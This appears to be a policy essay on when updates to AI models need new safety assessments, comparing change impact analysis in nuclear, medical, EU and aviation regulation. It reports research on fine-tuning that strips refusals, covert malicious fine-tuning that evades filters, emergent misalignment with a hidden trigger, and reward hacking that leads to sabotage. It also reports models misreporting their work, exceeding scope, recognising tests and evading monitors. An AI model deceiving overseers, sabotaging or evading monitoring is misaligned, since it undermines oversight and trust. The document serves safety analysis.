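A margin of twelve points may not be enough. R1 scored 40 points higher on competition maths than the version of V3 that DeepSeek had already released, and Astra gained 80 points at low effort from a change of harness. A margin wide enough for gains of that size would cover most of the scale and put nearly every capable model under the strictest safeguards. A margin measured in compute has a similar problem. Many of the techniques in the 2023 study were worth more than a sixfold increase in compute on their best benchmarks, which would have exceeded Anthropic's old sixfold buffer if those benchmarks had measured dangerous skills. Davidson and colleagues also don't know how much improvement several techniques could provide in combination.

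Long tasks also give little warning before a model becomes dangerous. In the 32-step example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time almost never finishes. At 90% per step it finishes 3% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 19% of the time. A safety margin based on completed attacks would barely change during most of this improvement. One based on individual steps would shrink earlier, although somebody would still have to decide which success rate per step is too close.

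The safety margin a developer needs also depends on whether it can add safeguards later. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can do so when a new harness turns out to make the model more dangerous, so the margin only has to last until the next test. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer do this, and the margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the model.

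## Changes that weaken safeguards or alter behaviour without raising capability

A model can become more dangerous without getting better at anything. A safety argument that relies on refusals, filters or the model's good behaviour can fail even if every capability score stays the same, whereas an argument that the model lacks a dangerous skill fails only if the model gains that skill.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 95% of the answers it does give. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets through. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 70%, one in 67 does. Someone who tries 50 different wordings then has about a 53% chance of success, up from 2.5%, even though fine-tuning added no knowledge and the filter works as well as before.

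### What fine-tuning does to refusals

Williams and colleagues give the example of a downstream developer who takes a model trained to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons and overrides that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The model then complied with most of their harmful test requests.

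Their other result matters more for honest companies, because nobody had tried to weaken the refusals. When they fine-tuned the same model on ordinary, harmless instruction data, the share of test requests that drew a fully harmful answer rose from around 5% to over 30%. For Meta's Llama 2, the share rose from under 1% to between 16% and 19%.

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). If later training alters those tokens, the model goes on to answer the request using knowledge that safety training never removed. Fine-tuning methods that limit changes to the first few tokens preserved more of the refusals.

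These models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues used commercial fine-tuning services to make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Newer models appeared to be more vulnerable than older ones. Because this was a deliberate attack, the results don't measure how much safety a 2025 model loses when a company fine-tunes it on ordinary data such as insurance claims.

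Refusals can also weaken when the original provider updates its own model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. It traced some of the drop to grading errors, but the rest looked like a real regression on requests about illicit activity. The new version still did better than the GPT-5 Instant of the previous October, so whether the safeguards had weakened depends on which earlier version is the baseline.

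Distillation loses safeguards because the parent model's filters stay on its provider's servers, and the new model learns to refuse only if it is trained to. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also help with attacks. The distilled model may be weaker than its parent, so comparing their capabilities would not reveal these risks.

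### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that aren't in the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example recommending that AI enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

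According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The control conditions help to show what caused it:

| What GPT-4o learned from | Misaligned answers to open questions | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not disclosed | About 20% on the selected questions | Low |
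| Secure code | Practically none | Low |
| Insecure code that the user wanted for a class | Practically none | Low |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Few | High |

The models in the first and third rows were trained on the same kind of flawed code, so learning to write it can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. The apparent intent behind the code also seems to matter. The first and last rows show that losing refusals and becoming misaligned are different failures. A company that checked only whether a model still refused harmful requests would have passed the model trained on undisclosed flaws.

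Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026.

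Ordinary commercial fine-tuning is unlikely to produce these rates, because the researchers chose questions that tend to reveal the problem and nearly all of their training examples were bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that the behaviour appeared in their tests only when at least a quarter of the data was incorrect. A company with a few careless examples among thousands is probably safe from this particular effect, but one that fine-tunes on years of unchecked customer advice might not be.

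### Causes and remedies

Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity into features and found one that was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. They think the model learns to produce bad answers partly by taking on the character of someone who would write them, and then acts as that character everywhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier alignment training. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that has lost its trained character has to take on another.

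Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on only a few hundred correct examples, but someone has to notice the problem before they can fix it this way.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a version of the problem that bears directly on the June update's reinforcement learning on programming problems. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

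Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools. A check based on chat questions would have missed this. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because cheating no longer implied bad intent. This fits the result with insecure code requested for a class.

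### Testing models whose weights anyone can change

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that someone will remove its refusals. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a capable, well-funded attacker could make the larger one by fine-tuning it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained that model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas.

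The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. In biology it may have been marginally more capable than the best existing open models, but it didn't substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

With this approach, the safety argument no longer relies on the model's refusals, so it still holds if someone removes them. But it depends on OpenAI's researchers having improved the model at least as well as anyone who tries later. Part of the reassurance comes from the comparison with other open models, which gives little evidence of whether those models are safe.

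A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of those subjects and performed as well as the others on other subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, these models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could.

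That is a strong result compared with the ten examples of 2023, but 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion the researchers trained each model on. A modifier could use hundreds of times more and stay under the EU's one-third threshold. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A search tool could supply that information, so a developer that relies on filtered data should treat adding one as a change to its safeguards.

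### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Journal's text in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

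The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. If that's right, a developer can cause this kind of regression by training for something customers want. OpenAI didn't yet know the cause, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the company planned to investigate it.

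GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse but was also better at completing hard tasks from start to finish, so it is only a partial example of this kind of change. A trigger based on capability might well have called for a new assessment. But an assessment consisting only of hacking and biology tests would not have shown that the model misreported its own work. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which carries the Reuters account, attributes the decision to shelve the model to alignment tests.

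Behaviour doesn't improve steadily from one version to the next, whereas general ability tends to. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did so. GPT-6 Astra then looked better, with about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the model's refusals in response. A company can therefore release a model that does somewhat worse than its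 predecessor on safety tests, and the company itself decides how much worse is acceptable.

Two other changes make the test results less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. His claim is hard to prove, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

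### Which triggers would notice

A compute trigger would miss changes like these. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the 6,000 examples of insecure code come to 6 million tokens. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a company could repeat that fine-tuning about a million times before it reached one third of that amount. A capability trigger would also fail, because a model that has lost its refusals or started to lie about its work needn't score higher on any capability test.

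A materiality test can catch such changes if it explicitly covers propensities or safeguards, as Measure 7.6 of the EU Code does for propensities. Under such a test, the provider of GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to ask whether its earlier argument relied on the model reporting its actions honestly. But the wording only helps if someone measures the behaviour, and a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service has little reason to test its answers to unrelated questions, such as how it would rule the world.

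Telling a 0.1% rate of serious misbehaviour from a 0.2% rate takes about 23,500 tasks per version, by the same formula that gives the number of attempts needed for a simulated cyberattack. That is feasible when the tasks are ordinary coding jobs that software can replay and grade, as OpenAI's 54,000 were. It would be a heavy burden for a small company that modifies a model, but such a company could still rerun a standard set of refusal tests after each round of fine-tuning.

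### What the provider keeps when customers fine-tune through an API

When customers fine-tune through an API, the original provider can do much of this checking. It can screen the training data, test the resulting model before the customer gets access, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers in 2024, it said it would continuously run automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitor how people used them.

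In the invented example, after fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, about 1.5% of dangerous requests get through when the filter is working. That rises to 30% without the filter, which a modifier running its own copy of the model can switch off.

The screening has known gaps. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues built a training set in which every example looked harmless by itself. The GPT-4 model they fine-tuned on it followed harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the attack evaded data inspection, safety tests, and input and output filters. A provider that knows about this attack can look for it, but it also has to detect each new way of disguising harmful training data.

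These controls also work better against misuse than against bad conduct by the model itself. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own API, using data that contained no request a filter for weapons or hacking advice would recognise. Such a filter would also miss an agent's false report that it had finished its work, because the report contains nothing dangerous. To catch it, the provider would have to compare the report with what the agent did, which requires access to the customer's tools and records as well as the model's answers.

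## Which parts of an earlier safety argument still hold

A provider that has to repeat an assessment under the EU Code of Practice can reuse the parts of the old one that are still appropriate. To decide what to reuse, it needs to know which evidence and assumptions each claim in its safety argument depended on. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power face the same problem when they alter an approved design, and they solve it with a method called change impact analysis.

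### Following a change through an argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a version of the method that they developed at the University of York. It starts with a diagram in which each claim sits above the evidence or smaller claims that support it. The diagram also links claims to their context, which includes the assumptions and operating limits under which they hold. When something changes, engineers take five steps:

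1. They recognise that the change could challenge the argument.
2. They mark the requirements, evidence or context that it contradicts.
3. They follow the links from there to every claim the change might affect.
4. They choose a repair.
5. They start at the highest damaged claim and work down, restating claims and replacing evidence until the argument holds again.

If a piece of evidence fails, every claim that relies on it is in doubt, and so are the claims above those. If an assumption fails, the doubt also spreads downwards, because an assumption made for a claim applies to everything beneath it. The third step therefore tends to mark too many items, and an engineer has to decide which of them the change really affects. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason for each "no-impact" decision, since a wrong decision can hide the full effect of a change.

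Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the code put the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool. The 2.7-second figure loses its support, but the tests still support the five-second claim with more than half the limit to spare. The engineers correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If it now gives 2.9 seconds, they update that figure and leave the five-second claim unchanged. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin to a car's crumple zone because the margin absorbs the change before it affects higher-level claims.

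The first step can be the hardest, because a safety argument can fail even when nobody has changed the design. Some British trains sound a buzzer when the driver passes a red signal, and the safety argument assumes that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. Staff at an AI company who review hundreds of false alarms from a misuse filter every day could also start dismissing them by reflex.

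Checking which parts of a safety argument still hold after a change is slow. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the research, found that companies still do it by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. The published methods for automating it overestimate how much of the argument a change affects.

### One argument and three changes

Suppose the company with the January model also argued that releasing it would not seriously help anyone carry out a biological attack. The argument has two independent branches. One claims that the model can't give serious help, and the other that refusals and filters would stop misuse even if it could. The company has four pieces of evidence:

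- The model scored 15 points below the company's danger level on written virology tests.
- In a trial, novices with the model planned laboratory work no better than novices with a search engine.
- The model refused 99% of dangerous requests.
- The filters blocked 95% of the dangerous answers it did give.

The company also assumed that it would run the model on its own servers, that the model would have no laboratory tools, and that any dangerous help would reach the user as ordinary text.

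**A distilled version.** The company trains a smaller, cheaper model on the January model's answers. Strictly, none of the old test results describe this model, because all its weights are new. But the company can still use some of them if it can support the new claim that the smaller model is no better at biology than the January model. To check this, it repeats the written tests, which are cheap. If the smaller model scores well below the January model, the company has good reason to think it would give novices no more help, and can probably skip a second trial. The Code's "similarly safe or safer" route relies on much the same reasoning.

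That reasoning is much weaker if the company also trained the smaller model on other material, such as virology papers, because the parent's abilities are then a poor guide to the most the smaller model can do. The company has to repeat the refusal tests in any case, since a distilled model refuses only if its developer trains it to. The filter results mostly carry over if the company runs the same filters on the same servers, though it should check that they work on the smaller model's phrasing. If the company publishes the weights instead, the filter results no longer apply, and the argument depends entirely on the model's inability to help.

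In a coding update, the company gives the January model more reinforcement learning on programming problems. Although none of the training data concerns biology, the company has to test the model before marking all the biology evidence "no impact". It has no theory showing that training on code leaves the model's biology abilities unchanged. The tests again start with the written questions, where a two-point rise in the score would fall within the 15-point margin.

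An unchanged written score is only weak evidence that the result of the novice trial still holds. The trial measured help with a long plan, and a model that reasons better or gives up less easily might provide more of that help without knowing any more virology. A smaller repeat of the trial would be sensible. The refusal tests also need repeating, including on tasks with tools, because Anthropic found that misbehaviour learned in coding environments could persist in those environments after it had disappeared from conversation. The filters haven't changed, but a model that is better at programming might more easily put dangerous instructions into code, and the filter tests may not have covered this.

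**Laboratory tools.** The company connects the model to software that designs DNA sequences and to a service whose robots carry out experiments, without changing the weights. The model's score on the written tests, which it takes without tools, would stay the same. But the whole inability branch depends on the company's assumption that the model would have no laboratory tools, so the company has to repeat the novice trial with them.

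The same change weakens the evidence from the filter tests, because both branches of the argument assumed that the model's help would arrive as text. The tests showed that the filters catch dangerous text, which is no evidence that they would catch a dangerous DNA sequence or a list of commands for a robot.

| Evidence | Distilled version | Coding update | Laboratory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written virology tests | Repeat | Repeat | Still accurate, but no longer enough |
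| Novice trial | Reuse if the new model scores clearly lower | Repeat on a smaller scale | Repeat with the tools |
| Refusal tests | Repeat | Repeat, including tasks with tools | Reuse for conversation, add tests for tool requests |
| Filter tests | Reuse after a check, unless the company publishes the weights | Reuse, add tests on code | Add tests on sequences and robot commands |

Kelly and McDermid recommend supporting important claims with independent kinds of evidence. If two independent lines of evidence each have a 5% chance of being wrong, both are wrong one time in 400. If there is also a 2% chance that both rest on a false assumption, the chance that both are wrong rises to about one in 45.

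According to Kelly and McDermid, engineers may be able to repair an argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the context or finding more evidence. The company could restrict the context by offering the laboratory tools only to research institutes it has checked, which is quicker than a new trial. But this would add a claim to the argument, that the checks keep out people who mean harm, and the company would need evidence for it too.

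### Safety cases for models that keep changing

The older methods assume that an approved design stays the same for a while. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI, where developers discover a model's abilities after training it. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the provider has updated it without notice.

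*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that links the claims in a safety argument to current measurements, so that a change in a measurement alerts the developer to the claims that depend on it. Part of the idea comes from automated vehicles, whose developers monitor "safety performance indicators", measurements with a threshold attached. Lee and colleagues build on the proposal and add a reusable pattern for arguments about updated models.

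Crossing a threshold doesn't always mean that the argument is wrong. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, the developer should look for the cause, and in the early stages of commercial use may only need to correct the assumptions behind the indicator or its threshold. That is reasonable when a first guess was poor, but a developer in a hurry could also move the threshold because it takes less work than repairing the argument.

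In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), each claim about an autonomous system carries a label showing how much work it takes to replace the claim's evidence. Software repeats the easy checks, and people handle the complex or important ones. In the biology example, the company could run the written tests after every update and reserve the novice trial for larger changes. The danger is that results from the trial, which comes closest to measuring real harm, get older while the test results stay current.

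Indicators only cover what somebody decided to measure, and connecting the laboratory tools might not have changed any of them at first. A written limit on the argument would have worked better here. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme (secretly work against its developers). The review recommends that a safety case for a model in use list the events that require a reassessment, such as model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. The safety case should also specify the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds outside which it no longer holds. If the January argument had been limited in writing to a model without laboratory tools, it would have been clear without a test that the argument lapsed when the tools were connected.

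Some changes happen outside the company. Under the approach in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), developers would revise their arguments when someone discovers a clever jailbreak, or when the parts of an attack that don't involve AI become easier. Cheaper laboratory equipment could therefore weaken the claim that the January model gives no serious help, because a little advice might now be enough for an attack.

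### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training itself, before there is a finished model to assess. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

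The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should, among other things, avoid rewarding a model for cheating, limit how often it may recognise that it is in a test, and use a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover use of the model by employees or customers.

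OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release.

A model's weights change throughout a training run, so evidence about its behaviour starts to go out of date immediately. When OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more heavily on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during training. Change impact analysis supports this choice, because training the model doesn't alter the sandbox. But whether the sandbox will hold depends on how good the model is at breaking out, and training may improve that ability. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape. Those results also go out of date as models improve, so the company would have to repeat the attempts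 with the newest version during a run.

### Nuclear plants

The regulators of other dangerous products have had to write down when a change needs fresh approval. The US nuclear rule is section 50.59 of the federal regulations, published in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator of a nuclear plant may make a change without prior approval only if it requires no amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence and would do none of the following:

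- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report already evaluates
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
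- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis.

The word "minimal" came from an earlier dispute about small changes. The old rule required approval for any "unreviewed safety question". A paper from the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 1999) describes a staff proposal to delete that term and allow changes that involve minimal increases.

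The rule is easy to apply to the laboratory tools in the biology example, because they make possible a kind of accident that the old argument did not cover. It is harder to apply to the coding update, because the company would have to know whether any increase in risk was minimal.

The last criterion would also be useful for AI. A nuclear operator needs approval to change an element of its evaluation method unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can switch to another method only if the regulator has approved that method for the purpose. Under a similar rule, an AI developer whose new model fails a test couldn't switch to an easier test and claim that the old safety argument still holds.

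An operator that decides it needs no approval must write down why. At least every 24 months, it must also send the regulator a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. A similar requirement in the EU Code would give the AI Office a list of the updates that providers judged immaterial, without making them wait for permission.

The rule protects less well against small changes that add up. For each new change, it treats the safety report as already including the changes from earlier evaluations, so several minimal increases could accumulate, much as they can when an AI developer compares each update with the previous release. The limits on the radiation barriers are the best protection against this, because an operator needs approval to exceed or alter them by any amount.

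### Medical AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from new data would need constant applications, so the FDA lets makers get approval for some changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which the FDA kept in the version it issued in August 2025:

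- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. If the retrained software misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. According to Healthcare Dive, planned changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

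The FDA also limits which version of a device can serve as a baseline for comparison. Many makers get approval by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, makers must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under that plan. They can use a modified version as the baseline only after the FDA has later reviewed that version separately.

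An AI developer could write a similar plan for its coding update. It might promise to release the update only if the model scores no more than five points higher on the virology tests and still refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests. This would be stricter than a general promise to look for material changes, because the developer would have to choose the tests and pass marks before it saw the results or had a launch date to meet.

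Such a plan would still be less reliable for a general-purpose model. Software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin does only one task, and its maker can test it on images that doctors have already diagnosed. A language model can be used for almost anything, so it could pass every test in the plan even if its behaviour had changed on a subject the plan didn't cover.

### High-risk AI systems in Europe

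The EU AI Act also gives providers of high-risk systems a reason to plan changes in advance. They must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts from a new assessment any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could plan monthly retraining within stated limits on accuracy and bias, and would not need a new assessment each month.

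This is much like the FDA's arrangement, except in who checks the plan. For many high-risk systems, including those for hiring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to agree that the planned changes are safe. A vague plan could therefore exempt many changes from a new assessment. The provider would still have to meet the Act's requirements, and an authority could challenge it later, whereas the FDA would raise any objections before the first sale.

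| | When a change needs new approval or assessment | Treatment of planned changes | Who checks before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | It meets any of eight criteria or requires new technical specifications | No general exemption | The operator, then the regulator if a criterion applies |
| US medical AI | It affects intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Exempt if they follow an authorised plan | The FDA, when it reviews the plan |
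| EU high-risk AI systems | It is unplanned and affects compliance or intended purpose | Exempt if part of the first assessment | Often only the provider |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of regulators and manufacturers concentrating on what has changed. The US regulator certified it in 2017 as a modification of the 737, which was first approved in 1967. The new version had larger engines mounted further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

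Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when two different kinds of measurement agreed, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds. That version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing still assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement and correct it. In October 2018 and March 2019, crews on two flights failed to regain control after a sensor fault, and 346 people died.

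In change impact analysis, the assumption about pilots was part of the context for Boeing's whole safety argument on MCAS. Boeing should have re-examined that assumption when it extended the software to low speeds, because a crew that can correct one small stabilizer movement may not cope with repeated large ones while several other alarms are sounding.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, examined the certification in 2019 and found that the process had not adequately dealt with cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. The rule for changed aircraft let Boeing concentrate on the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected, without analysing every interaction across the whole aircraft. Using change impact analysis to decide what to redo is safe only if engineers correctly work out what the change affects,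 which had become difficult after fifty years of modifications.

An AI developer can run into the same problem much sooner. Within a year, a model might get a coding update, a new harness, a longer reasoning limit and a relaxed filter, each with a sensible note on why the old argument still holds. None of those notes would necessarily cover the four changes together. The obvious protection is to reassess the whole product periodically, as the EU Code requires for a provider's most capable models.

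### Where a model differs from a machine

Change impact analysis saves work because most changes to a machine affect only part of it. The flaw in the reactor's timing tool, for example, didn't affect the strength of the containment building. But a model uses the same weights to answer questions about cooking, code and viruses, and emergent misalignment shows that training on one subject can change behaviour on others that seem unrelated. After even a small round of fine-tuning, anyone who applied the third step strictly would have to mark every piece of evidence about the model's behaviour.

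The method still works well for filters, tools and access limits, which a company can inspect and change separately. For weight changes, it mainly helps a developer decide which expensive tests it can skip based on the results of cheap ones. The developer needs evidence that the results of the two are related. If it ran both the written tests and the novice trial on five earlier versions, and the trial results rose and fell with the test scores, it has some basis for relying on the scores for a sixth. A developer that has run the trial only once has no such basis, because a single trial result can't show whether the two rise and fall together.

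AI safety arguments also tend to lack the numbers that other industries rely on. A nuclear operator can compare a change with an accident frequency in its safety report. According to the external review of DeepMind's argument, a quantitative summary of the remaining risk is standard in safety cases for systems this critical. Without one, assessors have no baseline for applying a phrase such as "more than a minimal increase". Margins are hard to set for the same reason. Engineers know how many seconds the reactor's computer has to spare, but nobody can predict how many of the 15 points on the virology test an update will use up.

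Responsibility is also harder to divide. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) points out that assumptions valid in one context may be invalid in another. A start-up that connects the January model to its own laboratory robots can't simply adopt the original provider's argument, which assumed there were no such tools. It has to write its own argument, which will depend on test results for the January version. If the provider switches to the June version without notice, the start-up can't take even the first of the five steps, because it doesn't know that anything has changed. The provider could avoid this by announcing each update, keeping the old version available while customers repeat their tests, and telling them which of its own claims it has had to reopen.
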